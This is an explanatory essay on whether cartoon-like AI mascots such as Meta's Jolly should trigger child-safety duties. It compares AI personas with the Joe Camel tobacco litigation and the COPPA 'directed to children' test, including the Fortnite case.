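# Should AI Characters That Attract Children Trigger Child-Safety Duties?

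## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Some AI companies give toy-like mascots to products they reserve for adults. For example, Meta's assistant Muse is for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Its mascot, Jolly, looks so much like a Labubu doll, a collectible plush monster, that Dellinger joked about a copyright suit in *Don't Believe His Lies* (2026). The question is whether such a character should be enough to trigger child-safety duties, whatever the company says about its audience.

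Child-safety duties are obligations that a company owes because children use its product, or might. They range from asking a parent's permission before collecting a child's data to keeping sexual content out of a conversation. Regulators of cigarettes, betting and video games argued over what attracts children long before chatbots became common, and much of the legal vocabulary comes from those disputes and from privacy law. That vocabulary fits AI products imperfectly, because an AI character talks with users as well as attracting them.

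### What character design covers

Character design means the look, name, voice, tone and manner of speech a company gives a product's character. People notice the look first, and designers work it out in fine detail. The makers of Tolan, an app that matches each user with a cartoon companion, debated whether to give the figures eyebrows, which looked a little goofy but made the faces far more expressive. They also debated fingers, which would allow a thumbs-up but make the figures less magical and more human.

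Manner of speech is just as much a choice. In the experiment in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), researchers made a chatbot more or less humanlike by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The changes covered response speed, text length, emojis, warmth and emotional language. The researchers also took account of typing errors, which had come up as a human trait in an earlier part of the study.

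Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a dental appointment. One version replies that the appointment is now on Thursday at ten. Another squeaks "Yay!", makes a pun about the tooth fairy and says it missed the user all day. Both do the same job, perhaps with the same underlying model. They differ in vocabulary, humour and affection, which are part of character design even though a picture of the mascot would not show them.

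Developers can set these traits at many points. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) lists the choice of training data, later fine-tuning, system prompts, public documents that state a model's intended values, and decisions about what to show the user. According to the same paper, most chatbots end up with a single default persona, a friendly and helpful assistant, although the range of possible characters is much wider.

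Young children also want a talking toy to be friendly. When children invented AI toys for the study *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), warmth was the most common type of personality, with 48 of the 71 designs including traits such as kind, caring, happy or cute. A warm manner alone therefore does little to distinguish products for children from those for adults. A familiar toy or character may be a better sign that a product is for children. The children in the study started from dolls, stuffed animals and media characters, which can have an identity and a set of games before anyone adds AI.

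### How an AI persona differs from a printed mascot

An AI persona is a character through which an AI system speaks or acts. The developer, a user or a third party may have created it. By comparison, the maker of a cereal-box mascot fixes its appearance and slogan before printing, so every shopper sees the same drawing and a regulator can judge it by looking at the box.

An AI persona, unlike a printed character, responds to the child. The experiment in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) used a red panda named Fluffo, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and told stories with young children. A printed panda could also have had Fluffo's expressive face and home in the nearby mountains, but Fluffo greeted each child by name, asked open questions and worked the child's words into the story.

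Such replies matter because they encourage children to treat software as a person. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of earlier research, identified several features that have this effect, including humanlike personas and voices, a chatbot that introduces itself as "your AI friend", and fantasy characters that seem alive because their speech, movements and images match. A cereal mascot can also suggest friendship, but it can't respond to a child as a friend would.

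A persona's replies also depend on what the user has already written, so a nine-year-old talking about a school play and a lawyer talking about a contract may meet rather different versions of the same character. A regulator who opens a new account and asks a few questions will therefore see only some of what the product does.

Users can also change the character deliberately. Muse users can name their agent, create an avatar and customise how it communicates, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Tolan gives each new user a finished character, then lets them change its colours, hair, face, clothes and voice. Users made more than 10,000 unique versions during a limited early launch. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* notes that language models, especially those with little fine-tuning, will drop their default personality when a prompt describes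 another one.

All this makes it harder to say whose design a regulator is judging. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent companies that offer AI companions an *Order to File a Special Report*, which requires them to explain how far the company, its users or both determine a character's profile, design and communication style. The order defines an AI companion character as "a behavioral and communicative profile or persona" that governs how the product responds to users. This definition does not include appearance, so a plain text box with a playful manner could have a character in the FTC's sense, while a silent cartoon in the corner of the screen probably would not be one.

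### Trigger, duty and liability

People who ask whether a child-safety law should cover a product may be asking what fact makes the law apply (the trigger), what the law then requires (the duty), or who is legally responsible for a breach (liability).

A child-protection law can apply to a product without imposing any duty on the point that worries parents most. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is an example. Its trigger is either a service that is "directed to children" or a company's actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child. Its duties concern data. EPIC's *Children's Privacy*, an overview by a US privacy organisation, lists verifiable consent from a parent before a company collects a child's personal information, a detailed privacy policy, and limits on how much the company collects and keeps. Liability falls on the "operator", which the eCFR, the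 US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines as whoever runs the service commercially and collects the data, or has someone else collect it on their behalf. The FTC can impose civil penalties, and state attorneys general can also enforce the Act. But none of the listed duties would stop a chatbot from flirting with a child whose parent had agreed to the data collection.

Other laws impose other duties:

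- Age assurance covers any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, from a request for a birth date to a check of an identity document.
- Content limits keep certain material, such as sexual conversation or encouragement of self-harm, away from children.
- A risk assessment obliges a company to study how its product could hurt children and to decide what to do about it.
- Marketing limits restrict how and where a company advertises, or which characters may appear in its advertisements.

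Legislators can combine several of these in one law. In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media announced joint support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed California measure (Common Sense Media, 2026). It would require age assurance, guard against emotional dependency and simulated romance, give parents control over their children's use of AI, and ban advertising targeted at children.

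A heavier duty should require stronger evidence to trigger it. If a cartoon face obliged a company only to check ages, a wrong call would take a little of adult users' time and some of their privacy. If it obliged the company to remove everything unsuitable for a seven-year-old, a wrong call would spoil the product for the adults it was built for. Someone could reasonably accept a cartoon face as grounds for age checks but not for removing all that content.

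Liability gets complicated when several parties build one character. Suppose a film studio owns a talking bear's famous face, a toy company sells the bear, an AI laboratory supplies the language model, and a parent picks the voice. The face may be what attracts children, but that does not settle which company had to ask for the parent's consent, or which should pay if none of them did. The FTC order requires companies to describe any third party's role in generating a character's output and to hand over the relevant agreements.

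### Intent, audience and design as grounds

Most arguments about triggers appeal to developer intent, to audience composition or to design signals.

Developer intent is the maker's aim of reaching children, as shown by its plans, research, marketing or statements. For example, a company would show this intent if it listed eight-year-olds as the first market in its launch plan for a plain grey quiz bot.

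Audience composition is the number or share of a product's actual users who are children. For example, a third of a recipe bot's users might be under 13, even though the bot has no character.

A design signal is a product feature that a regulator treats as evidence that the maker aimed the product at children or that it attracts them. For example, if a tax assistant for adults appears as a giggling cartoon duckling, the duckling is a design signal.

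The evidence for each is in a different place. Proof of intent is mostly in a company's own files, so outsiders seldom see it unless a court or regulator compels disclosure. Proof of audience depends on knowing users' ages, and a company that never asks may not know them. Anyone can see the duckling, though people can disagree about what it means. The FTC order covers all of this evidence. It demands growth plans and target audiences, monthly user numbers by age group, the 100 most popular characters in each age group, and an account of how the company designs its characters.

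A design signal can also be used in a law in two ways. It can be evidence of something else, as in the COPPA rule, where animated characters are one factor to weigh along with the actual and the intended audience, or it can be the trigger itself. If a law simply prohibited cartoon animals in tax software, the company could not defend its duckling by proving that no child had ever opened the program, but that proof would count heavily in its favour if the law treated the duckling only as evidence.

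Cuteness doesn't clearly show that a character is meant for children, because it appeals to adults too. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua for *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (2026) that people may infer from a cute and friendly character that an AI agent is safe, trustworthy and easy to use. The tax company may have drawn its duckling to calm nervous taxpayers, but children could still like it.

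### Who counts as a child

The age limit varies by law. COPPA protects children under 13. Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. By default, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets young people agree alone to an online service's use of their data from age 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. Britain's Online Safety Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. In the FTC order, "children" are under 13, "teens" are 13 to 17, and "minors" are everyone under 18. COPPA 2.0, a bill Congress has considered in successive sessions, would extend COPPA's protections to older teenagers, according to EPIC.

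Which design features are useful signals depends on the age chosen. A plush bear with a squeaky voice may delight a five-year-old but embarrass a fifteen-year-old. A moody, flirtatious anime character could attract plenty of fifteen-year-olds and hardly any five-year-olds. A regulator who looks only for toys and cartoon animals may miss products that appeal to teenagers, even where the law protects them as well as young children.

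### The legal tests in brief

"Directed to children" is COPPA's category for services aimed at under-13s, and regulators weigh several factors together to decide whether a service qualifies. "Mixed audience" services are the part of that category whose primary audience is not children. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) formally defined the term. Such a service may ask visitors their age in a neutral way before it collects their data, and then apply COPPA's protections only to those under 13. The name is misleading because a service must first qualify as directed to children. Having some child users is not enough, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out.

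Actual knowledge means that a company is aware that a particular user is a child, not just that it suspects some of its users are children.

British advertising rules contain two tests that can give opposite results. Material has "particular appeal" if it appeals more to under-18s than to adults, and "strong appeal" if it appeals strongly to under-18s, however much adults also like it. A film robot that 70% of under-18s and 80% of adults adore has strong appeal but not particular appeal, because adults like it even more. A puppet that 15% of under-18s and 5% of adults like has particular appeal but, on most readings, not strong appeal.

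The "likely to be accessed by children" test drops the comparison with adults. A service meets it if children will probably use it, whoever it was made for. The recipe bot with many under-13 users would meet this test even though it has no childlike features. The tax software with the duckling would meet it only if children were likely to use the software.

A companion chatbot is an AI system designed to hold a continuing, human-like social relationship with its user. Statutes differ on which systems count, and the FTC's order is broad. It covers generative AI products that can simulate human-like communication, and its examples include professional advice as well as emotional support and entertainment. The FTC order could cover the tax duckling because it gives tax advice, while a law limited to systems that form a continuing social relationship with the user would probably exclude it.

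## Joe Camel and the ban on tobacco cartoons

Around 1987, the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company began advertising Camel cigarettes with a cartoon camel known as Old Joe or Joe Camel. The character had an oversized nose and a busy social life, and it appeared in print and on billboards. Most states soon banned the sale of cigarettes to anyone under 18. Thomas Lauria, a spokesman for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, said, "We don't want kids for customers," according to Education Week (1992).

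Critics thought the Joe Camel drawing proved that R.J. Reynolds was targeting young people. The dispute ended in 1998 with two separate bans, one on cartoons in tobacco advertising and one on targeting young people. The cartoon ban is the clearest example of a law-like rule triggered by a design signal.

### What the 1991 studies found

In December 1991, the medical journal JAMA published several studies of cigarette advertising and young people. In the most quoted one, *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues (1991) tested 229 children at ten preschools in two Georgia cities. One at a time, each child received 22 cards with brand logos and one with a health warning, and placed each card on one of 12 products pictured on a board. The logos gave no clue to the product. The Marlboro man, for instance, was not smoking. A child who guessed at random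 would be right about 8% of the time.

| Card | Correct product | Children who matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Disney Channel (Mickey Mouse's silhouette) | Mickey Mouse | 91.7% |
| Chevrolet | Car | 54.1% |
| Old Joe | Cigarette | 51.1% |
| Marlboro man | Cigarette | 27.9% |
| Camel and pyramids | Cigarette | 27.1% |
| The word "Camel" | Cigarette | 18.0% |
| Surgeon General's health warning | Cigarette | 10.0% |

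Recognition of Old Joe rose from 30.4% among three-year-olds to 91.3% among six-year-olds, who knew the camel about as well as they knew Mickey Mouse. That comparison made the study famous, but it is based on only 23 six-year-olds, 21 of whom recognized Old Joe. Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that their convenience sample left out children cared for at home and that their new method would be hard to validate.

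The comparison between Old Joe and the camel with pyramids is more telling because both advertise the same brand. Almost twice as many children matched Old Joe. The cartoon style may have made him more memorable, but Reynolds had also built its advertising around him, so children may simply have seen him more often.

Chevrolet's result is a reason not to read too much into recognition. Slightly more children matched Chevrolet's logo to its product than matched Old Joe to his, and few people would conclude that Chevrolet had designed its logo for four-year-olds. A correct match shows that an advertisement reached a child and that the child remembered what it advertised. The child may still dislike the character, the product or both.

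Mizerski (1995), in *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category*, studied children's attitudes to products as well as their recognition of characters. Children of the same ages again recognised Joe Camel at high rates. Recognition and a favourable attitude to the product generally rose with age, but cigarettes were the exception. Apparently, a small child could know what Joe Camel sold without liking it. This is good evidence against treating recognition as attraction, but it is less reassuring about later smoking, since a six-year-old's opinion of cigarettes may not last until fourteen.

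In the same issue of JAMA, DiFranza and colleagues reported that Camel's share of under-age smokers had risen steeply since the campaign began. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Joe Camel’ Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says* later reported that the share rose from less than 3% in 1987 to between 13% and 16% in 1993.

Market share is a more direct measure of harm than recognition, but it also doesn't show whether the campaign persuaded children to start smoking. If 100 teenagers in a town smoke and ten of them switch from Marlboro to Camel, Camel's share rises by ten percentage points while the number of teenage smokers stays the same.

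*Pack of Lies*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defended Reynolds by arguing that teenage smoking stayed level while the Joe Camel budget was growing, then rose in three of the years after Reynolds began to cut it. National smoking rates have many causes, so this pattern doesn't rule out an effect from the campaign. The article also put Camel's share of the market among 12- to 17-year-olds below 4%, lower than before Joe Camel existed. That is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times figures, and the number of young people who smoked Camels remained unsettled.

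Fischer and colleagues wrote of the companies' denials that "their intentions are irrelevant if advertising affects what children know." But the FTC had to show more than an effect on children's knowledge.

### Why the FTC voted both ways

The FTC examined the campaign under its power to stop unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. No one disputed that cigarettes were dangerous, so the hard part was connecting the cartoon to a child's decision to smoke.

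In 1994, the commissioners voted three to two to close the investigation. In a joint statement, the majority conceded that people might find a link between the cartoon and children's smoking intuitive, but wrote that "the evidence to support that intuition is not there" (attached to *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga*, 1997). Reynolds' side had relied on work by the economist J. Howard Beales, whose 1993 study found that advertising had no important effect on teenagers' decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Choice Defended Tobacco Ad*. Beales later became the FTC's head of consumer protection.

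Members of both houses of Congress then asked the FTC to reconsider. The agency also obtained new company records, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted in *FTC votes to send Joe Camel packing* (1997). In May 1997, the commissioners voted three to two to bring a case. "Joe Camel must grow up or go away," said Jodie Bernstein, the agency's consumer-protection director, in the FTC press release.

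The FTC's *Complaint* (1997) alleged that, before the Joe Camel campaign, Reynolds had decided it needed to attract "presmokers", "learning" smokers and people choosing their "first usual brand". By 1984, some employees had recommended a formal programme to win first-brand smokers. According to the complaint, Reynolds then used Joe Camel to make the brand attractive to younger smokers, and after the launch Camel's share among smokers under 18 became larger than its share among adult smokers.

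None of those marketing terms specifies an age, and an eighteen-year-old can be a first-brand smoker. But the FTC pointed out that many people become regular smokers before 18, so a campaign for beginners would draw in children. *Camel Cigarettes*, a collection of company documents compiled by the anti-smoking group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, quotes one that describes "the 14-24 age group" as "tomorrow's cigarette business". In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler, ruling in a civil racketeering case against Reynolds and other tobacco companies, concluded that the perceived need for more young customers had led to Joe Camel.

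The FTC drafted its complaint so that it wouldn't have to prove that Reynolds was seeking child customers. It alleged that Reynolds "knew or should have known" that the campaign would have substantial appeal to children as well as to adult smokers. On that theory, a company could not defend a character by showing that adults also liked it, or that nobody at the company wanted child customers.

The two dissenters were unconvinced because their objection had never been mainly about intent. Azcuenaga found that the new material did not strengthen the case the commissioners had rejected in 1994. Starek (1997), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Roscoe B. Starek, III*, still did not see enough evidence that the campaign was likely to make children start or continue smoking. He also wanted to wait because settlement talks between the states and the tobacco companies might produce much the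 same restrictions without a trial.

Starek was right about the talks. Reynolds had already replaced the campaign by the time the trial opened on November 9, 1998. Two weeks later, Reynolds and other manufacturers settled with the attorneys general of 46 states and five other jurisdictions, according to the FTC's *Order with Respect to Protective Order* (1999). The same day, Reynolds asked the judge to dismiss the FTC's case for lack of proof that Joe Camel had caused children to smoke.

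The judge never ruled on that request. In January 1999, the commissioners dropped the case because, according to the FTC's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (1999), the settlement had achieved most of what they wanted. The settlement, which Reynolds had agreed to, banned cartoons and paid for public education against under-age smoking. A federal survey would also start collecting data on which brands young smokers used, which both sides had lacked. The commissioners agreed with the judge that the FTC might prove its case without a single definitive scientific study, but they gave no opinion on whether it had done so, which left the argument about causation unresolved.

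### Two bans in one settlement

The cartoon ban applies to advertising, promotion, packaging and labelling. The definition, in R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), an online copy of the 1998 text, covers a drawing "or other depiction", so a photograph can qualify. A depiction needs to meet only one of three criteria:

- It uses "comically exaggerated features". Joe Camel's nose is an obvious example, but a judge has to decide whether an exaggeration is comic as well as whether it exists.
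- It gives human characteristics to animals, plants or objects, or uses a similar technique. A camel enjoying a party meets this criterion easily, as would almost any talking AI mascot, including Muse's Jolly.
- It shows unnatural or superhuman abilities. The agreement's examples are imperviousness to pain or injury, X-ray vision, tunnelling at very high speeds and transformation.

The definition explicitly names Joe Camel, the character that had started the dispute, as a cartoon. It exempts images that were already in use on tobacco packaging or in corporate logos on July 1, 1998. A company could therefore keep an animal that was already on its packets, though a new drawing of the same animal might be unlawful.

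None of the three criteria refers to children. The cartoon ban also does not exempt adults-only places, although other parts of the agreement do. Under the agreement, a company could give out free cigarettes in a bar that checked everyone's age at the door, but could not put a cartoon on the packets.

Unlike the cartoon ban, the ban on youth targeting depends on a company's conduct rather than the look of its advertisement. The *Master Settlement Agreement*, which the California Attorney General provides as a scan of the official text, prohibits "any action, directly or indirectly, to target Youth" in tobacco marketing, where youth means people under 18. It also prohibits actions whose primary purpose is to start, maintain or increase smoking by young people. A page of plain text could break the targeting rule if a company used it to pursue teenagers, but a state would have to show what the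 company was doing. The agreement defines "cartoon" and "youth" but not "target".

### A tractor, some televisions and a disputed cartoon

Reynolds tested the limits of the cartoon definition in November 2007 with a four-page Camel advertisement in *Rolling Stone* magazine, promoting "The Farm", a campaign about independent music. Courthouse News described a collage of livestock, crops and a tractor beside stereo equipment and televisions. The pages folded out around a feature on independent bands. The magazine had illustrated that feature with a planet that had human features, a guitar-playing robot and a rocket-powered loudspeaker.

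At least eight states took Reynolds to court. The Washington Attorney General's *Tobacco Co-Chair McKenna Seeks Order Against RJR Rolling Stone Cartoon Ads* announced that the state was seeking more than $3.5 million for Washington alone. Judges had to decide whether the company's collage was a cartoon and whether Reynolds was responsible for the magazine's drawings.

The Washington Court of Appeals (2009) overturned a trial judge's ruling and held that the collage did break the agreement. It agreed with the judge that Reynolds was not liable for the magazine's drawings. The agreement covers cartoons that a company uses or "causes" others to use, and the court found that Reynolds had not caused the magazine to use these. The result is odd from a child's point of view, because only the photographs counted against the company, though the robot and the planet looked much more like a children's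 cartoon.

Illinois appeal judges reached a similar result on the collage. Their opinion, quoted in Tobacco Control Laws' *State of Illinois v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co., et al*, described man-made objects that grew into "flowers" and took to the air. That was an unnatural ability, and the definition lists transformation as an example. But the same judges found no cartoon in the campaign's video or on its website, because those images lacked comically exaggerated features, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *People v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2011).

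Courts elsewhere disagreed:

- In California, the appeal court upheld an order in the state's favour in 2010, as McConnell (2011) recalled in *In re Tobacco Cases I*.
- In Ohio, the appeal court sided with Reynolds, accepting that the company had no say over the magazine's layout, according to *Reynolds Wins Camel Ad Case in Ohio* (2010).
- In Pennsylvania, a trial judge ordered Reynolds to pay $302,000 or buy a full-page anti-smoking advertisement, as The Spokesman-Review reported. An appeal court later ruled that the advertisements were not cartoons, according to Law360's *Camel Rolling Stone Ads Aren't Cartoons*.

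Reynolds settled with Connecticut without a ruling, paying $150,000 and agreeing to end the Farm campaign, as the state Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Announces $150,000 Settlement With R.J. Reynolds Regarding Cartoon Cigarette Ads* (2010).

The courts decided these cases based on tractors, flowers and page layout. The definition of a cartoon did not require a state to prove that any child had opened the magazine, liked the collage or smoked a Camel afterwards.

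### California's case over magazine readers

California used the youth-targeting ban against Reynolds in a case about ordinary magazine advertisements. The settlement does not specifically mention magazines, but the state's lawyers argued that Reynolds was targeting teenagers "indirectly" by failing to take meaningful steps to avoid reaching large numbers of them, according to California Healthline's *State Asks Superior Court Judge to Impose $20M Fine Against R.J. Reynolds*. The California Attorney General alleged in the complaint that the company's placement schedules exposed nearly every young person in the state to its advertisements many times.

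In 2002, Judge Ronald Prager found that Reynolds had broken the ban and ordered it to pay $20 million and take reasonable measures to reduce teenagers' exposure relative to adults'. Reynolds appealed, disputing the finding that it had targeted youth and objecting that the order was too vague (McDonald, 2004, *People Ex Rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*).

The appeal court unanimously upheld the finding. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with R.J. Reynolds to Reduce Tobacco Ads*, the court reasoned that teenagers had seen the magazine advertisements at levels substantially similar to adults, and that this showed an intention to target them. The state did not need a company memo stating that intent, because the court inferred it from the audience the company had repeatedly paid to reach.

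That inference is reasonable for a company that buys advertising space from a published schedule, because it chooses each magazine and can find out who reads it. The inference would be weaker against a company that didn't know its product had spread among teenagers. It became harder to call the exposure an accident the longer Reynolds continued after learning who was seeing its advertisements.

The court told Prager to recalculate the penalty and tie it more closely to the effect on California's teenagers. Reynolds then settled for $11.4 million in penalties and $5.9 million in costs. It also agreed not to advertise in any magazine with a teenage readership of 15% or more, as California Healthline reported in *R.J. Reynolds Settles Advertising Lawsuit for $11.4M in Penalties*. The arguments about intent had ended in a numerical limit on audience composition, which an advertising manager can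 check before buying a page. That is much easier than guessing what a court will regard as indirect targeting.

### Certainty and precision

The cartoon ban let the states avoid the question of whether Joe Camel led children to smoke, which had divided the FTC for years. The FTC's lawyers had submitted about 2,000 exhibits to a judge and still had no ruling on it. Under the settlement, a state could end a campaign by showing that its ads used cartoons. The ban also helped companies, at least in clear cases, because they could easily tell that a smiling cartoon animal in sunglasses was prohibited.

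The ban was harder to predict in less clear-cut cases. Appeal courts in Washington, Illinois and California ruled against Reynolds over the *Rolling Stone* pages, while those in Ohio and Pennsylvania ruled for it. Because the ban defined cartoons in detail, the two sides argued about whether images such as a television turning into a flower fit the definition, rather than about children.

The cartoon ban was also a poor way to identify advertisements that reached or attracted children. It could prohibit a collage for rock fans even if no child had liked it, but it did not apply to a magazine campaign that reached nearly every teenager in California, as long as the pictures were not cartoons. California had to use the targeting clause against that campaign. Without that clause, Reynolds could have complied with the cartoon ban while advertising to the same young readers.

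Even an unnecessary ban on a cigarette cartoon did little harm, because the company lost a picture and adults could still buy the same product. The California Supreme Court noted that the manufacturers had also accepted the restrictions in a contract and waived any constitutional objection to them. A legislature that imposed a similar ban on AI characters would have to defend it against free-speech claims. The ban would also restrict more than advertising, because an AI character's voice and manner are part of the service that adults use.

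## Fortnite, Genshin Impact and the US children's privacy rule

Cartoons count for less under COPPA, the US children's privacy law, than they did under the tobacco settlement. An animated character is one piece of evidence that a service is aimed at under-13s, and other evidence may outweigh it. The US government has used this approach against the makers of two cartoon-style games, Fortnite and Genshin Impact. Both companies had said their games were not for children.

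### Two routes to the same duties

COPPA applies if a service is directed to children or if the company actually knows that a user is a child. A company has more to gain from not knowing its users' ages under the actual-knowledge test.

The operator of a general-audience service does not have to ask users their age. The FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide* says that an operator that asks in a neutral way may rely on the answer, even if a child lies. The guide gives staff views and does not bind the commissioners. COPPA's duties begin when the operator learns that a particular user is under 13.

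The rule covers a service directed to children even if the company does not know that any of its users are children. The company must treat every visitor as a child unless it qualifies for the mixed-audience exception. The staff guide warns that a service may still be directed to children even if its terms of service ban them. An AI company that reserves its product for adults but gives it a toy-like mascot is therefore more likely to be covered on this ground than for knowing that a user is a child.

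COPPA also covers products that several companies build together. The operator of a child-directed service is strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) when another company collects personal information through the service. When it published its amended rule, the FTC (2025) explained that the other company is liable only if it actually knew the service was directed to children. A company that sells a talking toy bear would therefore be liable for the data an AI laboratory collects through the bear, while the laboratory would be liable only if it actually knew the bear was directed to children.

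### The list of factors

The eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions* sets out what the FTC considers when it decides whether a service is directed to children:

- subject matter, visual content and language
- animated characters, and activities or incentives for children
- music and other audio
- the age of models, and the presence of child celebrities or celebrities who appeal to children
- whether advertising on the service, or for it, is directed to children
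- "competent and reliable empirical evidence" about who uses the service
- evidence about the audience the company intended

Most of these factors are design signals, but the list also covers audience composition and developer intent. The rule doesn't assign weights to the factors or set a minimum number that a service must meet. The FTC considers all the circumstances together, and a factor that matters a great deal for one product may hardly matter for another.

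According to the staff guide, bright colours and animated characters can suggest that a service is directed at children, though the staff recognise that some animated characters are for a general audience. Subject matter can suggest the opposite. The guide says COPPA clearly would not apply to many traditionally adult subjects, such as finance, employment and politics, unless a company is actively targeting children. COPPA therefore probably doesn't cover the tax software with the duckling, but it might cover a service about dressing dolls.

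A general chatbot is harder to classify under the rule because its users choose the subject. The same assistant can explain a mortgage to one person and make up a story about a doll for another, so its look and manner matter more in deciding whether it is directed to children.

The test can also apply to part of a service. Suppose a general assistant has a separate bedtime-story mode with a talking bear. If that mode is directed to children, the company must treat everyone who enters it as a child, although it may check ages instead if children are not the mode's primary audience.

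The outcome of a test this flexible is hard to predict. The FTC will not give an opinion on whether a particular service is directed to children, and the staff guide suggests that companies that are unsure ask a lawyer or an approved self-regulatory programme.

### What the 2025 amendments added

The amended rule lists four kinds of evidence that the FTC may use to judge a service's actual or intended audience: marketing plans and materials, representations to consumers or third parties, reviews by users or third parties, and the ages of users on similar services. The FTC said it was describing its existing practice, not widening the test. Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the amended rule. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* listed no later amendment as of August 13, 2026.

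Most people who commented on marketing plans and representations supported including them, partly because companies control what they plan and say. Reviews and similar services were more contentious, and TechFreedom (2024), a US technology policy group, recommended dropping both.

Objectors pointed out that a company does not write its reviews, and that a competitor could post fake ones to make a service seem aimed at children. Companies usually cannot see the ages of their rivals' users, and the rule does not say what makes a service "similar". Some objectors also argued that Congress had chosen actual knowledge as the standard for general services. Judging a company by its rivals' audiences, they said, would bring in constructive knowledge, which means treating a company as if it knew what it should have found out.

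The FTC kept both reviews and rivals' audiences as evidence, but replied that they might receive little weight, since reviews can be unrepresentative or fake. It added that many companies already follow their reviews and study their competitors, and that the rule does not require them to monitor everything. This is a fair answer to the complaint about cost, but it does less to make the rule predictable, because the FTC may still use reviews against a company that had no duty to read them.

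The "similar services" example could be especially hard to apply to AI characters because the answer could depend largely on which services the FTC chose for comparison. If it compared a plush-looking assistant with office software, the users of similar services would be mostly adults, but if it compared the assistant with virtual-pet games, many would be children.

### The percentage the FTC did not adopt

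The FTC also asked whether it should exempt a service if the operator analysed its audience and found that no more than a certain percentage of users were likely to be under 13. That limit would have been similar to the 15% teenage readership at which R.J. Reynolds agreed to stop advertising in a magazine.

One FTC-approved self-regulatory programme supported the idea because companies could then study their audiences without fear of creating evidence for a future case against them. The present rule can give companies a reason not to study their audiences closely, which is a real weakness.

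Most commenters on the question opposed the exemption. They warned that companies might manipulate the figures, that audiences change, and that methods of estimating age are unreliable. Several also noted that counting children would mean collecting more data about everyone. One industry commenter argued that the number of child visitors should not be decisive on its own, because the content and the operator's intent were more relevant.

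The FTC decided against the exemption because it thought that a percentage might not fit a test with many factors and that small companies would struggle to pay for the analysis. A small percentage can also be a large number of children. If 1% of a chatbot's 100 million users were under 13, a million children would be using it.

### Mixed-audience services

In the mixed-audience test, the FTC uses the same factors to decide first whether a service is directed to children and then whether children are its primary audience. It gives "primary" its ordinary meaning of first in rank or importance and sets no precise threshold here either.

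A service can therefore pass the first step because of its design, even if most of its users are adults. One industry commenter worried that a general service would become mixed audience simply because it had nothing unsuitable for children, and the FTC agreed that suitability alone did not make a service child-directed. By that reasoning, an AI assistant does not become a children's product just because it is polite and refuses to discuss sex.

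According to the FTC staff guide, a form where users freely enter their month and year of birth is a neutral way to check ages. Warning under-13s that they will lose features makes the form no longer neutral, because it encourages them to lie. A company also cannot replace the question with a maths problem, since many children could solve it and some older users could not.

The staff guide also says that a mixed-audience service, unlike a general-audience service, may not block the children it identifies. It can offer them different features or avoid collecting their data. This would have an odd result for an adults-only AI product if the FTC decided that a toy-like mascot and other evidence made it mixed audience. The company could not comply simply by turning children away at sign-up. It would have to make a version children could use or change whatever had made the product child-directed.

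### The case against Fortnite

In July 2017, Epic Games launched Fortnite, an online game in which players build forts and shoot at one another. The game went on to have more than 400 million players. Epic said in its privacy policy that it did not direct its games to children. The US Department of Justice, acting on behalf of the FTC, disputed this in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022).

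The complaint's evidence about design began with the game's cartoonish graphics and bright animation. Players arrive in a flying blue school bus, build things, and "eliminate" opponents without blood. The government compared the shooting to laser tag. It also cited in-game concerts by musicians popular with children, including Ariana Grande and BTS. These features fit the list of factors, but most would also appeal to a nineteen-year-old, so on their own they would have made a rather weak case.

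The evidence of intent was stronger. In internal messages, Epic employees agreed that the game's themes should generally be "relevant to a 8-14 y.o." and wrote that the experience had to allow for "parental comfort for ages 10+". Epic also approved many licensed goods. Hasbro advertised Fortnite-branded Nerf guns in media aimed at boys aged 6 to 11. Child-sized outfits made up more than half of the Fortnite costumes that one Halloween chain sold between 2018 and 2020. By the first half of 2020, Fortnite merchandise had brought in more than $1 billion in gross sales, mostly from toys.

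Epic began licensing Fortnite merchandise after the game launched, and may have done so because it noticed that children liked the game and decided to profit from that. The merchandise therefore does not prove that Epic designed the original game for children. This matters much less under COPPA than it would under a law based only on the maker's original plan, because under COPPA a company's later marketing is also evidence of its intended audience.

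For the audience, the government relied on a 2019 survey of weekly players:

| Age group in the US | Share who played Fortnite weekly |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 53% |
| 13 to 17 | 33% |
| 18 to 24 | 19% |

Epic received the results and a private briefing before publication. In the survey, the game was most popular among the youngest group, but the figures do not show what share of players were under 13. If every year of age had the same number of people, 10- to 12-year-olds would make up about 35% of the weekly players aged 10 to 24. The figures do not cover players outside that range.

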